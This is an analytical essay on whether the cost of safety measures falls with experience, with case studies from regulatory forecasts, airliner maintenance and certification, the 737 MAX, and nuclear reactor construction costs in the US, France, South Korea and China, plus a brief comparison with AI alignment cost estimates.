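Carmakers dropped their opposition to air bags in the early 1990s, when driver's air bags proved popular with buyers. *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005) tells this story from the side of the insurers who had campaigned for the bags. The popularity of air bags also lowered the official cost of requiring them. OMB put the cost of the government's 1993 air-bag rule at $3 billion a year, assuming that carmakers would have supplied half of the bags anyway. The total cost of the bags was therefore about $6 billion a year, and the lower figure doesn't mean that air bags had become cheaper.

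Regulators can also get costs wrong. For the high-mounted rear brake light, the regulator forecast a cost of no more than about $7 per car, while industry estimated up to $17. The actual cost was about double the regulator's forecast. Harrington and colleagues left this rule out because they were studying environmental and workplace regulation, so their figures provide little evidence about cars.

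### Which rules get a second look

Few rules have had their predicted costs compared with their actual costs. The US Office of Management and Budget counted 190 rules since 1981 with costs or benefits of more than $100 million a year, and believed that nobody had re-examined most of them.

Very expensive rules are especially likely to be missing from comparisons of predicted and actual costs. In November 2000 OSHA issued a rule on workplace strain injuries that OMB recorded as costing $4.8 billion a year. Congress and the president repealed it four months later, so it has no actual cost to compare with the forecast. Other rules survive because the government relaxes them. Farber notes in *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs* that regulations often contain escape hatches in case compliance costs far more than expected, and EPA repeatedly lowered its renewable fuel targets when supplies fell short.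 Repealing and relaxing rules both keep expensive outcomes out of the record. An exaggerated forecast can also block a rule that would have been cheap, which biases the record somewhat in the other direction.

Advocates also choose cases that support their position. In a policy brief defending environmental regulation against the charge that it costs too much, the Smart Prosperity Institute (2015) claims that forecasts are usually at least double the actual cost and often ten times as high, and supports this with four case studies. Critics of regulation tend to cite whole programmes, such as Superfund, which began as a plan to clean up a few toxic waste sites and became enormous. Both sides can be right, since a single rule can cost less than forecast while regulators keep adding requirements to the programme.

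### Reading an early estimate

To show that learning lowered costs, a study needs at least two actual costs for the same level of protection, measured at different dates. Comparing a forecast with one later actual cost is not enough, however large the gap. The scrubber studies came closer because they followed a standard plant over many years, but some of the apparent decline came from correcting early estimates that were too pessimistic.

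Estimates of what AI alignment costs also include both predictions and measurements. Yudkowsky's suggestion that alignment might add 50% to development time is a prediction, and it could be too high or too low. Regulators' forecasts have tended to be high, but that alone is no reason to discount his, since he did not have to satisfy a court or rely on figures from companies opposed to a rule. A measured overhead is an actual cost. It may still fall as developers improve or replace the safeguard, but the history of exaggerated forecasts does not show that it will.

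## Case histories from airliner maintenance and certification

Since the 1960s, airlines and regulators have made several safety measures cheaper by learning more about how aircraft fail. They cut back routine overhauls, let twin-engine airliners cross oceans and found an affordable way to stop fuel tanks exploding. These savings came from knowledge about failure, unlike the learning curve Wright found in aircraft factories, which came from repetition. These cases can show how such savings come about but not how often, because they were picked for their falling costs and leave out the safety measures that engineers studied for years without making any cheaper.

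Flying became much safer over the same decades, whereas low costs at American coke ovens reflected low protection. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), put the worldwide risk of death at one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. The trend is uneven from year to year. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, counted 1.87 accidents per million departures in 2023 and 2.56 in 2024, though few of them killed anyone. Many changes contributed to the long decline in risk, so it doesn't prove that any particular saving was harmless, but it makes it unlikely that the industry as a whole saved money by accepting more deaths.

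### Overhauls that prevented few failures

Airlines used to assume that aircraft parts wear out, so overhauling them more often would make them more reliable. Mechanics removed each part and took it apart after a fixed number of hours, whatever its condition. By the late 1950s, airlines were questioning this practice because of its expense. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had also found that no feasible change in overhaul schedules would control the failure rate of certain engines. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978) describes the method that grew out of these doubts. Nowlan and Heap both worked in maintenance at United Airlines, and the US Department of Defense sponsored their book.

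United's engineers calculated the chance that a unit which had survived to a given age would fail in the next interval. For example, out of every 1,000 newly installed Pratt & Whitney JT8D-7 engines, 692 ran for 1,000 hours without failing and 639 ran for 1,200. The 53 that failed in between were 7.7% of those still running at 1,000 hours. If this percentage climbs steeply at some age, the item has a wear-out age, and an overhaul shortly before then may help. Most items had none:

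| How the chance of failure changes with age | Share of items |
|---|---|
| High at first, then low, then climbing steeply | 4% |
| Steady or slowly rising, then climbing steeply | 2% |
| Rising gradually, with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| Roughly constant after an early period | 89% |

Simple parts such as tyres and brake pads wear out, but a complex item can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age. Its failures are therefore spread over time, and no single overhaul date prevents many of them. Overhaul can raise the failure rate, because newly rebuilt units often fail early. But the percentages are shares of item types and don't reflect how dangerous a failure would be. The 6% with a clear wear-out age include parts of the aircraft's structure, and age limits on individual parts are still very important for preventing critical failures.

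The JT8D-7 became gradually more likely to fail with age, so overhauling it did prevent some failures. Nowlan and Heap's data give these results for a million hours of operation:

| Overhaul limit | Engines that fail | Working engines removed | Total sent to the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 0 | 552 |
| 2,000 hours | 416 | 302 | 718 |
| 1,000 hours | 368 | 825 | 1,193 |

The 2,000-hour limit prevents 136 failures but sends 302 working engines to the workshop. On workshop costs alone, it saves money only if overhauling a working engine costs less than 45% as much as repairing a failed one. An airline might accept a higher percentage if failures also caused expensive delays.

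Nowlan and Heap's decision procedure therefore starts with the consequences of a failure:

- If a failure could endanger the aircraft, maintenance must reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If no maintenance task can do so, designers must change the item.
- If the crew would not notice a failure, for instance in a backup system, mechanics must check the item on a schedule. Otherwise a second failure could find the backup already broken.
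- If a failure would only cost money, the airline tries to prevent it only when prevention is cheaper.

Where possible, mechanics look for early signs of trouble instead of overhauling an item at a fixed age. In one engine, 24 bolts held an air seal between two stages of the turbine. Mechanics turned the fan slowly by hand and listened for broken bolts rattling. The engine could stay in service with three or fewer broken bolts, but if four or more were broken, mechanics had to inspect the inside with a viewing instrument within 75 hours. This kind of check works only if mechanics can detect the early sign and still have enough time to act. When engineers lack the data to set an interval between checks, they start with a cautious one and revise it as they gain experience.

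The savings were large. The original maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8, an airliner from the 1950s, scheduled overhauls for 339 items. The programme for the later DC-10 scheduled seven. Those seven did not include the turbine engines, and dropping scheduled engine overhauls more than halved the number of spare engines needed to cover workshop visits. United spent 66,000 labour hours on major structural inspections of the Boeing 747 before it reached an interval of 20,000 hours between inspections. Under the old policies, reaching the same interval on the smaller and simpler DC-8 had taken more than 4 million labour hours.

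Both figures measure the work an airline did before it was confident enough to inspect so rarely, but people often misquote them. *The Savvy Aviator #47*, an AVweb column for aircraft owners, presents them as the labour needed during the first 20,000 hours of operation. Some of the sixtyfold difference may reflect what engineers had learned about jet airliners by the time the 747 entered service. Nowlan and Heap report that reliability did not suffer, and that a better understanding of failure improved it, but they were assessing a method they had helped to develop.

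The maintenance figures also leave out the cost of designing, building and carrying backups. Airlines could let many items run until they failed because designers had added backups for nearly every essential function. Maintenance costs clearly fell, but the figures don't show how much of the saving was offset by the earlier cost of those backups.

### Twin-engine flights across oceans

For decades an FAA rule kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport at single-engine speed. Airlines had to take longer routes or use aircraft with three or four engines. As engines became more reliable, airlines pressed for a longer limit. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency relaxed the rule in stages. It allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes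 on some North Pacific flights, and in 2007 it opened even more remote routes to twins.

The permissions depended on how often engines shut down in flight. Under the 1988 guidance, an aircraft and engine combination needed a rate of about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours to qualify for 120 minutes, and 0.02 or lower for 180 minutes. Applicants normally needed at least 250,000 engine-hours of service, and the FAA examined the cause of each shutdown. At a rate of 0.02, an engine type would have about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, so the investigations mattered as much as the number of shutdowns.

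A simple calculation shows why a better engine justifies a longer diversion. Let λ be the number of shutdowns per engine-hour, H the length of the flight in hours and T the length of the diversion. Either engine may fail first, so the chance of a first failure is about 2λH. The chance that the remaining engine then fails before the aircraft lands is about λT. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

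P ≈ 2λH × λT = 2λ²HT

With a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, λ is 0.00002. On an eight-hour flight the chance of a first shutdown is 0.00032, or 1 in 3,125. The chance of losing the other engine during a three-hour diversion is 0.00006. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 52 million flights. Other combinations give:

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Diversion | Chance of losing both engines |
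|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 hour | 1 in 25 million flights |
| 0.05 | 2 hours | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 0.02 | 3 hours | 1 in 52 million |
| 0.01 | 3 hours | 1 in 208 million |

By this measure, an aircraft with the more reliable engines is safer three hours from an airport than one with the less reliable engines is at one hour. Risk is proportional to the length of the diversion and to the square of the failure rate, so halving the failure rate allows a diversion four times as long at the same risk. The calculation somewhat overstates the danger because it assumes every failure happens at the farthest point from an airport.

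Its more serious weakness is that it assumes the engines fail independently. Two engines can stop for the same reason, and the FAA cites two cases in which they did. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner landed without power in North America because ground staff had loaded too little fuel. In 2001 another glided to an airport in the eastern Atlantic after its crew failed to realize that it was leaking fuel. Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. The chance of losing both on the eight-hour flight is then at least 0.00032 × 0.001, or about 1 in 3 million, which is 17 times the figure for independent failures. Making the engines more reliable would not help much unless it also removed the shared causes.

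The FAA therefore attached conditions to the longer flights. Airlines had to follow special procedures for maintenance on both engines, so that a mechanic would not repeat a mistake on the second engine. They also had to check the aircraft before departure, track each engine's oil consumption and show that systems such as fire suppression would last through the longest diversion. The 2007 rule also required new designs to alert the crew if too little fuel remains to reach the destination, early enough for them to divert safely.

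Under the permissions, twin-engine extended flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours or lower. Defense Daily calculated that at that rate, an engine would shut down on about one in 6,200 eight-hour flights. The FAA credits the improvement to better designs and to maintenance programmes that the permissions encouraged. Manufacturers had a commercial reason to make engines safer, because airlines could fly shorter routes with reliable engines.

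Measured rates are harder to use for a small airline. A fleet of 100 twin-engine airliners flying ten hours a day accumulates 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns without exceeding a limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. A fleet of ten accumulates 73,000, so a single shutdown puts it over the limit for a year. The FAA therefore does not withdraw permission solely because the rate is high. The airline must investigate the cause of each shutdown and report how it is correcting the problem, and the FAA considers further action only if more shutdowns suggest the corrections are not enough.

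The FAA expected the 2007 rule to cost $20.9 million over 16 years and to save some operators fuel. That figure understates the full cost of twin-engine safety, because the rule mostly formalized existing practice and airlines were already paying for the special maintenance. The research behind the rule also uncovered hazards that extra engines don't prevent. Boeing found that a modern four-engine aircraft that lost cabin pressure around the middle of a 16-hour flight might not have enough fuel to reach either end of the route at low altitude. The FAA responded by extending some of the requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines, so better knowledge led it to tighten one safety rule as well as relax another.

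### Fuel-tank inerting

On 17 July 1996 the centre fuel tank of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded shortly after take-off from New York, killing all 230 people on board. The tank was nearly empty, and the remaining fuel had given off flammable vapour. Inerting can prevent such an explosion by replacing some of the oxygen in the tank with a gas such as nitrogen, so that a spark cannot ignite the vapour.

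Early estimates made inerting look prohibitively expensive. In 1998 an FAA advisory committee concluded that onboard inerting equipment would cost at least $20 billion over ten years, according to the aviation journalist Ramon Lopez. FlightGlobal reported that the alternatives included cooling the tank by ventilating the space beneath it, at $3.5 billion over ten years, and adding inert gas before departure, at $3 billion. The FAA at first concentrated on removing possible sources of sparks. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group Final Report* put the cost of a planned rule on ignition sources at $1–2 billion.

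In 2001 a new working group compared inerting equipment at airports with several systems carried on aircraft, and again found inerting too expensive. *Inert gas fuel system too expensive*, a news report reposted on a pilots' forum, gives the group's estimate as $10–21 billion between 2005 and 2020. Paul Hudson, a consumer advocate on the parent committee, doubted the figure and questioned the aviation industry's influence on the group. But the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (2001) lists unions, regulators and an air-disaster group as joint authors with the trade associations. FlightGlobal reported that the group also recommended more research into a practical system.

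FAA engineers then developed a simpler system. It passed compressed air from the engines through membranes that removed much of the oxygen, and the nitrogen-rich air that remained flowed into the tank. FAA tests also indicated that reducing oxygen to about 12% would prevent an explosion, so the system did not have to reach the lower levels that earlier designers had aimed for. The regulator also accepted a small remaining risk. Its 2005 proposal allowed tanks in the fuselage to contain flammable vapour for up to 3% of the time, averaged across a fleet.

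The FAA estimated that the 2005 proposal would cost about $800 million over 49 years, including roughly $300 million to modify existing aircraft. The final rule, FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), described the technology as "vastly cheaper than originally thought". The rule covered about 2,700 existing aircraft and 2,300 not yet built. By then the prototypes had flown on three aircraft types, and airlines had tried approved systems on the 747 and 737.

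These figures are all forecasts for different fleets and periods, so dividing $20 billion by $800 million would not give a learning rate. The gap resembles the vinyl chloride case, in which manufacturers found a cheaper method that the regulator had not expected. With inerting, the saving came from better equipment and from working out how little the oxygen had to be reduced. It also took research by the regulator, after inerting had twice been rejected on cost in official studies.

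Even at the lower price, the case for the rule depended on a few accidents. Airlines pointed out that aircraft with heated centre tanks had suffered three explosions in 430 million flying hours, or about one per 140 million. The FAA chose one per 100 million, reasoning that its recent work on ignition sources had made the later years safer. With only three events, a 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 50 million hours to one per 700 million. The FAA also assumed that the existing work on ignition would prevent half of future explosions, while an airline association argued for 90%, which would have made inerting hard to justify.

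Experience since the first ignition rules supported the FAA's caution. Investigators found that a loose screw could fall into the windings of a fuel pump and cause a spark. Mechanics left a vent open on a Boeing 777 for more than 30 days, creating a path between the fuel tank and the hot brakes. In 2006 a wing tank exploded on a parked Boeing 727 after sleeving added to prevent sparks had worn through. Manufacturers' design reviews had missed all of these hazards. Inerting protects against sparks that nobody has predicted, but airliners need it in addition to the ignition work. The total safety bill for an airliner therefore rose, even though one safeguard was much cheaper than expected.

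### Flight software and the 737 MAX

Flight software has a cost that better knowledge has not removed. Its developers usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard that sets the amount of checking according to the worst effect a software fault could have. Each level comes with a list of objectives, such as tracing every requirement to a test. The most critical levels also require developers to show how thoroughly their tests exercise the code:

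| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | Minimum tests of a three-condition decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 4 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 2 |
| C | Major | 62 | 1 |
| D | Minor | 26 | None specified |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None specified |

The last column assumes that the program takes an action only if all three conditions are true. At level C, one test that triggers the action can run all the code. Level B requires tests of both outcomes, true and false. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least one more test than there are conditions. A decision with ten conditions would need at least 11 tests at level A but only two at level B. The higher levels also require people other than the developers to do more of the checking. The number of objectives is therefore a poor guide to cost, since the two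 that level A adds to level B can involve far more work than their number suggests.

As in aircraft maintenance, sorting faults by their consequences saves money by concentrating effort where a failure would do the most harm. But this depends on judging the consequences correctly, which Boeing failed to do on the 737 MAX, an updated version of its best-selling airliner. New engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a malfunction, so it did not classify one as catastrophic. It let MCAS act on the reading of a single sensor.

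Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators. According to a 2020 investigation by a US House committee, it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Boeing got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development but did not give the FAA a full reassessment of the danger.

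Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and by January 2020 Boeing estimated that the crisis would cost it nearly $19 billion. Before the FAA let the aircraft fly again, it required Boeing to make the software compare two sensors and required pilots to train in a simulator.

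Boeing's savings on the MAX depended on an assumption about how pilots would react, which it had not adequately tested with the alarms and confusion that a failed sensor would cause. Before the crashes, the MAX could have looked like another case of safety getting cheaper, because Boeing was building on a familiar aircraft and sparing airlines a training cost. The FAA, by contrast, had relaxed the limit on twin-engine flights after measuring how often engines failed, and it kept monitoring them afterwards.

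## Statistical studies of nuclear reactor costs

Nuclear reactors are the best-known example of a technology that became more expensive as its builders gained experience. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) compares the costs of plants in the United States and France, in 2010 euros. The American figure rose from about €600 per kilowatt of capacity at Turkey Point 3 in 1972 to about €8,500 at Shoreham in 1989. The French figure rose from €920 in 1980 to €2,200 in 2000. The paper gives these amounts per megawatt, but that must be an error, because a 1,000-megawatt reactor would then have cost less than €10 million.

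These are overnight costs, which leave out interest during construction, as if the builder had finished the plant overnight. They cover the whole plant, so they don't show how much was spent on safety. A rise could reflect more safeguards, higher wages or bad management, and most of the research since then has tried to separate such causes.

The American range also exaggerates the trend, because it runs from the cheapest plant in the data to the most expensive. Even plants completed in the same year under the same regulator could differ greatly in cost. Of those completed in 1986, Catawba 2 cost about €2,000 per kilowatt and Hope Creek €6,250.

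### The French programme

The American industry's rising costs could easily be blamed on its many builders and few repeated designs. France seemed a fairer test of whether experience makes reactors cheaper, because a single utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered every reactor and supervised its construction, designs were fairly standard, and regulation was stable. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that costs had risen substantially even there, and called this "negative learning by doing". EDF had not published the cost of each reactor, so he estimated costs from public records of its yearly investment. By his estimates, the reactors finished after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much as those of 1974.

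France's national audit office published the construction costs of all 58 reactors in 2012. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used them to check Grubler's estimates, which turned out to be accurate for the early reactors and too high for the later ones. Costs had risen by 3.8% a year on average, compared with 9% in his series, and the last pair of reactors cost about 1.5 times as much as the first. Grouped by type, the audited costs in euros per kilowatt are:

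| Type | Size of each reactor (megawatts) | Number built | Average cost | First pair finished | Last pair finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 870 | 840 | 890–900 |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 1,070 | 820–1,220 | 1,090 |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 1,120 | 1,120 | 980 |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 1,280 | 1,530 | 1,290 |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 1,220 | 1,360 | 1,310 |
| N4 | 1,450 | 4 | 1,440 | 1,640 | 1,250 |

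Ranges cover pairs that EDF finished in the same year. In each of the last four types, the last pair cost less than the first. The average cost rose in four of the five changes of reactor type, so much of the increase came from moving to new designs. The figure of 1.5 depends on which reactors are compared. The N4 pair at Chooz, finished two years before the last pair, cost almost twice as much as the first French reactors.

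Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also tried to separate the causes by regression. They found no significant effect of size, construction time or experience in an ordinary regression, because EDF built larger reactors as it gained experience, and these took longer. They therefore combined seven variables into two composites and estimated the effects of those instead. On these estimates, each reactor of any type that EDF had completed raised the cost of the next by about 1.2%. Each one of the same size as the next lowered its cost by 0.5%, and each one of the same type lowered it by a further 0.6%. Another reactor of the same type adds to all three counts, so learning within a type roughly offset the general rise in cost but did not reverse it.

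Even this result is fragile. The method derives seven effects from two composites, so whether a variable's effect is positive or negative can depend largely on which other variables it moves with. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) also disputed the audited costs in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They wrote that the auditors had left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, which would raise the total from €73 billion to €83 billion. Adding these costs would steepen the trend only if the later reactors account for more of them.

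Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel obtained some of the missing costs from EDF. They put Chooz at €2,200 per kilowatt, well above the audited €1,640, and Tricastin 3 and 4 at €920, well below the €1,250 in the earlier paper. Neither paper explains the difference. French costs therefore rose by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.4, which is less than Grubler thought and far less than in the United States.

### The same builder and the same design

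Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel put the French and American costs together, 128 observations in all, to find out which kinds of experience make a reactor cheaper. Construction time complicates the question. Delay raises costs because workers and equipment stand idle, but a utility can also pay more to finish sooner. A simple regression of cost on time would mix the two effects, so they used a pair of equations:

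ln(time) = a + b × ln(expected demand) + effects of experience, standardization and other factors

ln(cost) = c + d × ln(time) + effects of experience, standardization and other factors

Expected growth in electricity demand appears only in the first equation. A utility that expects demand to rise has a reason to finish its plant quickly, but this expectation should not affect construction cost in any other way. Differences in construction time that result from expected demand can therefore show how time affects cost. By this method, a 10% longer construction period raised the cost by about 20%.

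The assumption about demand is questionable for the United States, where growth in demand slowed during the 1970s while the number of official safety guidelines rose from three in 1970 to 143 in 1978. If the new guidelines directly made construction more expensive, that expense could wrongly appear in the equations as an effect of delay.

For experience, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel looked at the architect-engineer, the firm that supervises construction and coordinates the suppliers. They divided all the reactors previously completed in the country into four groups. Doubling the number in each group had these effects:

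| Reactors already completed | Construction time | Cost, apart from the effect of time |
|---|---|---|
| Same firm, same design | No clear effect | 9% lower |
| Same firm, other designs | 2% longer | No clear effect |
| Other firms, same design | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Other firms, other designs | 10% longer | No clear effect |

Experience lowered costs only when the same firm built the same design again. After a small allowance for construction time, the learning rate is about 8%, somewhat lower than the 11% for scrubbers. (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel put the saving on a second reactor at 12.4%, but they treat the exponent in their equation as a percentage.) At 8%, a firm would have to build the same design more than 250 times before a reactor cost half as much as the first.

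The longer construction times in the other rows don't necessarily mean that experience slowed construction, because safety rules and national experience both grew over time. The equations allow for a smooth trend over time, but a burst of new rules would not follow one.

Standardization had a separate benefit that did not depend on past experience. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measured standardization by adding up the squares of each design's share of the reactors under construction. This index is 1 if all the reactors have the same design and 0.2 if five designs have equal shares. It averaged 0.15 in the United States and 0.47 in France, a difference that they estimate shortens construction by about 17%. They suggest that regulators take longer when they have to assess several designs at once, and that suppliers struggle with varied orders. In a larger sample of 286 reactors from six countries,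 including Japan, South Korea and Britain, less varied programmes also built reactors faster.

Invention had the opposite effect. When a country's stock of nuclear patents was 10% larger, its reactors cost about 14% more. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel attribute this to safety regulation, which they say led inventors to make reactors safer but more complicated. But they did not sort the patents by purpose, so their regression cannot separate the effect of safety features on cost from that of other complications.

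The studies also have different findings on how a reactor's size affects its cost. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that a reactor 10% larger cost about 5% less per kilowatt, whereas Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that the larger French reactors cost more. Every increase in size in France came with a new design, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of a new design using the French data alone.

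### Reactors in other countries

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) argued that earlier researchers had generalized from too few countries. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs had risen much more slowly in most of these countries than in the United States, and had fallen continuously in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

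South Korea had several advantages that the French and American studies suggest would lower costs. According to a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, where two of the three researchers worked, the country first imported large foreign reactors and only later developed its own design. A single utility designs, builds, owns and operates all the country's plants.

Koomey and colleagues replied that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs had fallen since about 1970. Its figures came from the utility, and nobody had independently audited them. The falling costs in the early American data came from small demonstration plants and from reactors sold under turnkey contracts, in which the supplier delivers a finished plant. Koomey and colleagues doubted that much could be inferred from these about the far larger reactors that followed. They also complained that the data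 were unavailable, but the Breakthrough Institute has since offered them for download.

Their other main objection was that overnight costs leave out interest. In the United States, interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65% for those begun a decade later, according to *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020). Even if the overnight cost had not changed, this would have raised the total cost by 86%. Some of that increase came from higher interest rates, which make any slow project more expensive, not just reactors.

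Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues (2017) argued in *Cost overruns and financial risk in the construction of nuclear power reactors* that Lovering and her colleagues' conclusions apply more narrowly than claimed. For example, a steady average cost does little to reassure an investor if every plant goes over budget. The overnight cost of American plants begun after 1970 exceeded the original estimate by 241% on average, whereas regulators have more often overestimated the cost of safety rules.

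Despite the tone of their dispute, both sides concluded that no single learning rate applies to nuclear power, and that experience mattered less than how each country organized and regulated its industry. The data from Lovering and her colleagues show that costs need not rise as steeply as they did in the United States, but give much weaker support for expecting costs to fall.

### Three Mile Island

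In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Many American reactors were under construction at the time, and regulators responded with new requirements. Making a wall thicker costs relatively little before builders pour the concrete, but afterwards they may have to tear out finished work.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate that the accident lengthened construction in the United States by about 31% and had no significant effect in France. They find no clear effect on American costs apart from this delay, which implies a cost increase of 69% in their main version and 34% when they include patents. The effect on cost is therefore probably substantial, but its size is very uncertain.

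A simpler comparison gives a much larger effect. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports from the study by Lovering and her colleagues that reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. But some of this gap would have appeared without the accident, because costs were already rising and most of the 143 safety guidelines date from before it. Koomey and colleagues add that 40% of American nuclear project cancellations also came before it. Not every reactor became slow or expensive to build. St Lucie 2 in Florida took six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

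### How much of the American rise came from safety

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the overnight costs of 107 American plants and found a learning rate of -115%, meaning that each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity multiplied the cost by 2.15. At that rate, three doublings make a reactor about ten times as expensive. The theory that designs with interlocked parts improve slowly cannot explain this increase, because under that theory engineers discard any change that raises the cost.

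Eash-Gates and colleagues then looked separately at the four American reactor designs with the most capacity. Costs rose for all four as utilities built more plants, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that repeating a design saves money, because they did not separate repeat projects by the same firm from those by other firms, or adjust for delays and accidents. A firm could have learned from repetition while its costs rose for other reasons. Plants with the same reactor could also differ in many other ways.

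Detailed engineering estimates of the cost of one Westinghouse design rose between 1976 and 1987, and indirect costs, such as engineering, site supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. According to the government database behind the estimates, costs rose because of both the rapid growth of safety rules and the way companies reacted to it. Engineers kept changing designs, crews had to redo work, managers were preoccupied with inspections and morale fell. It is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to safety itself rather than to handling it badly.

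Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. They calculated its cost from the amount of each material, its price, workers' wages and how much material a worker installed per hour. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount a worker installed per hour fell by about 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. By 2017 Westinghouse had introduced a new reactor, the AP1000, which relies on natural air circulation to cool the building in an emergency. This design required a separate steel shell, about five times as thick as the steel in earlier designs, which was the largest single cause of the increase in the building's cost after 1987.

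Eash-Gates and colleagues then judged what lay behind each of these changes. Their results for the whole period are roughly:

| Cause | Share of the rise in direct cost, 1976–2017 |
|---|---|
| Research and redesign | 30% |
| Safety inspections and checks that slowed work on site | 30% |
| Other declines in productivity on site | 40% |

Safety as a whole probably accounts for more than the 30% attributed to safety inspections, because the thicker shell counts as redesign even though it was partly meant to make the reactor safer. If all the redesign were for safety, the share would be about 60%. These percentages apply only to the containment building, whose direct cost was 3–4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. The building may not be typical of the rest of the plant, because its main purpose is safety.

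The other declines in productivity had more ordinary causes. In a survey of workers at six plants, crews were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, and missing materials or tools accounted for about a quarter of the lost time. Productivity also fell in American construction generally, but five or six times more slowly. Attributing the whole rise in reactor costs to safety would therefore overestimate what safety cost.

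### China

*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He et al., 2025) found a different pattern in China, which has built the most reactors in recent decades. Construction costs there halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level while the fleet grew to 58 reactors in 2024. A reactor there typically takes five or six years to build, about half as long as in France or the United States.

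The researchers attribute the fall mainly to replacing imported parts with Chinese ones. Some domestic components, including tubes and pumps, cost half as much as the imports. Stable regulation, cheap state loans and steady orders also helped. Switching suppliers stops producing new savings once nearly all parts are domestic, which would explain why costs fell and then levelled off.

Experience seems to have played a small role. In the Belfer Center's *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, a seminar on the research, Shangwei Liu said that one of the two main domestic designs showed no significant learning. The other became cheaper, but he could not separate the effect of experience from the effects of switching to domestic parts and building more reactors at each site. Construction firms got faster at putting up the main structures, which are similar from plant to plant, but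 equipment installers got slower because the equipment varied between designs and grew more complicated.

Liu collected the costs, most of them unaudited, from news reports, industry publications and environmental assessments. To get overnight costs, he had to remove interest from many of them, and he assumed a rate of 3.5%. If the actual rate were 6% and builders spent evenly over six years, the overnight cost would be only about 7% lower, which is far too little to explain a halving. Costs for unfinished plants are less certain. The Taishan plant's final cost, for example, was about 70% above its initial estimate.

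China also has not matched its low domestic costs abroad. Liu estimated that a recent Chinese design costs about $2,000 per kilowatt in China and twice as much in Pakistan, the only country to which China has exported reactors.

The comparison with France originally made the French record look better than it was, because Liu and colleagues plotted Flamanville 3, a new French reactor, at about $4,000 per kilowatt. This was the lowest published estimate, and the final chart omitted the sign marking it as a minimum. French auditors put the cost at more than $10,000 in 2025. The dispute over whether French costs rose by a factor of 1.5 or 3.5 covers only reactors finished by 2002, and Flamanville 3 makes the longer trend much worse.

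### New AP1000 reactors and American rules

The AP1000 is a newer test case because American and Chinese companies have built the same basic design. Spangler, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*, report that the first Chinese reactors took almost as long to build as the two at Vogtle in Georgia, the first to enter service in the United States. The builders of a second Chinese series, begun in 2019, reached the main construction milestones in 48% less time on average, with less variation between plants. According to Alva Energy, a company whose staff helped write the report, the first of these to be completed, a larger version at Shidao Bay, was connected to the grid after about 5.3 years, compared with roughly nine for the first series.

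Most of the second series was still under construction in 2025, so the figures for the later milestones come from only a few reactors. They also measure time, which is easier to check in China than cost. Still, they are good evidence that builders can avoid many of the delays that come with a new design.

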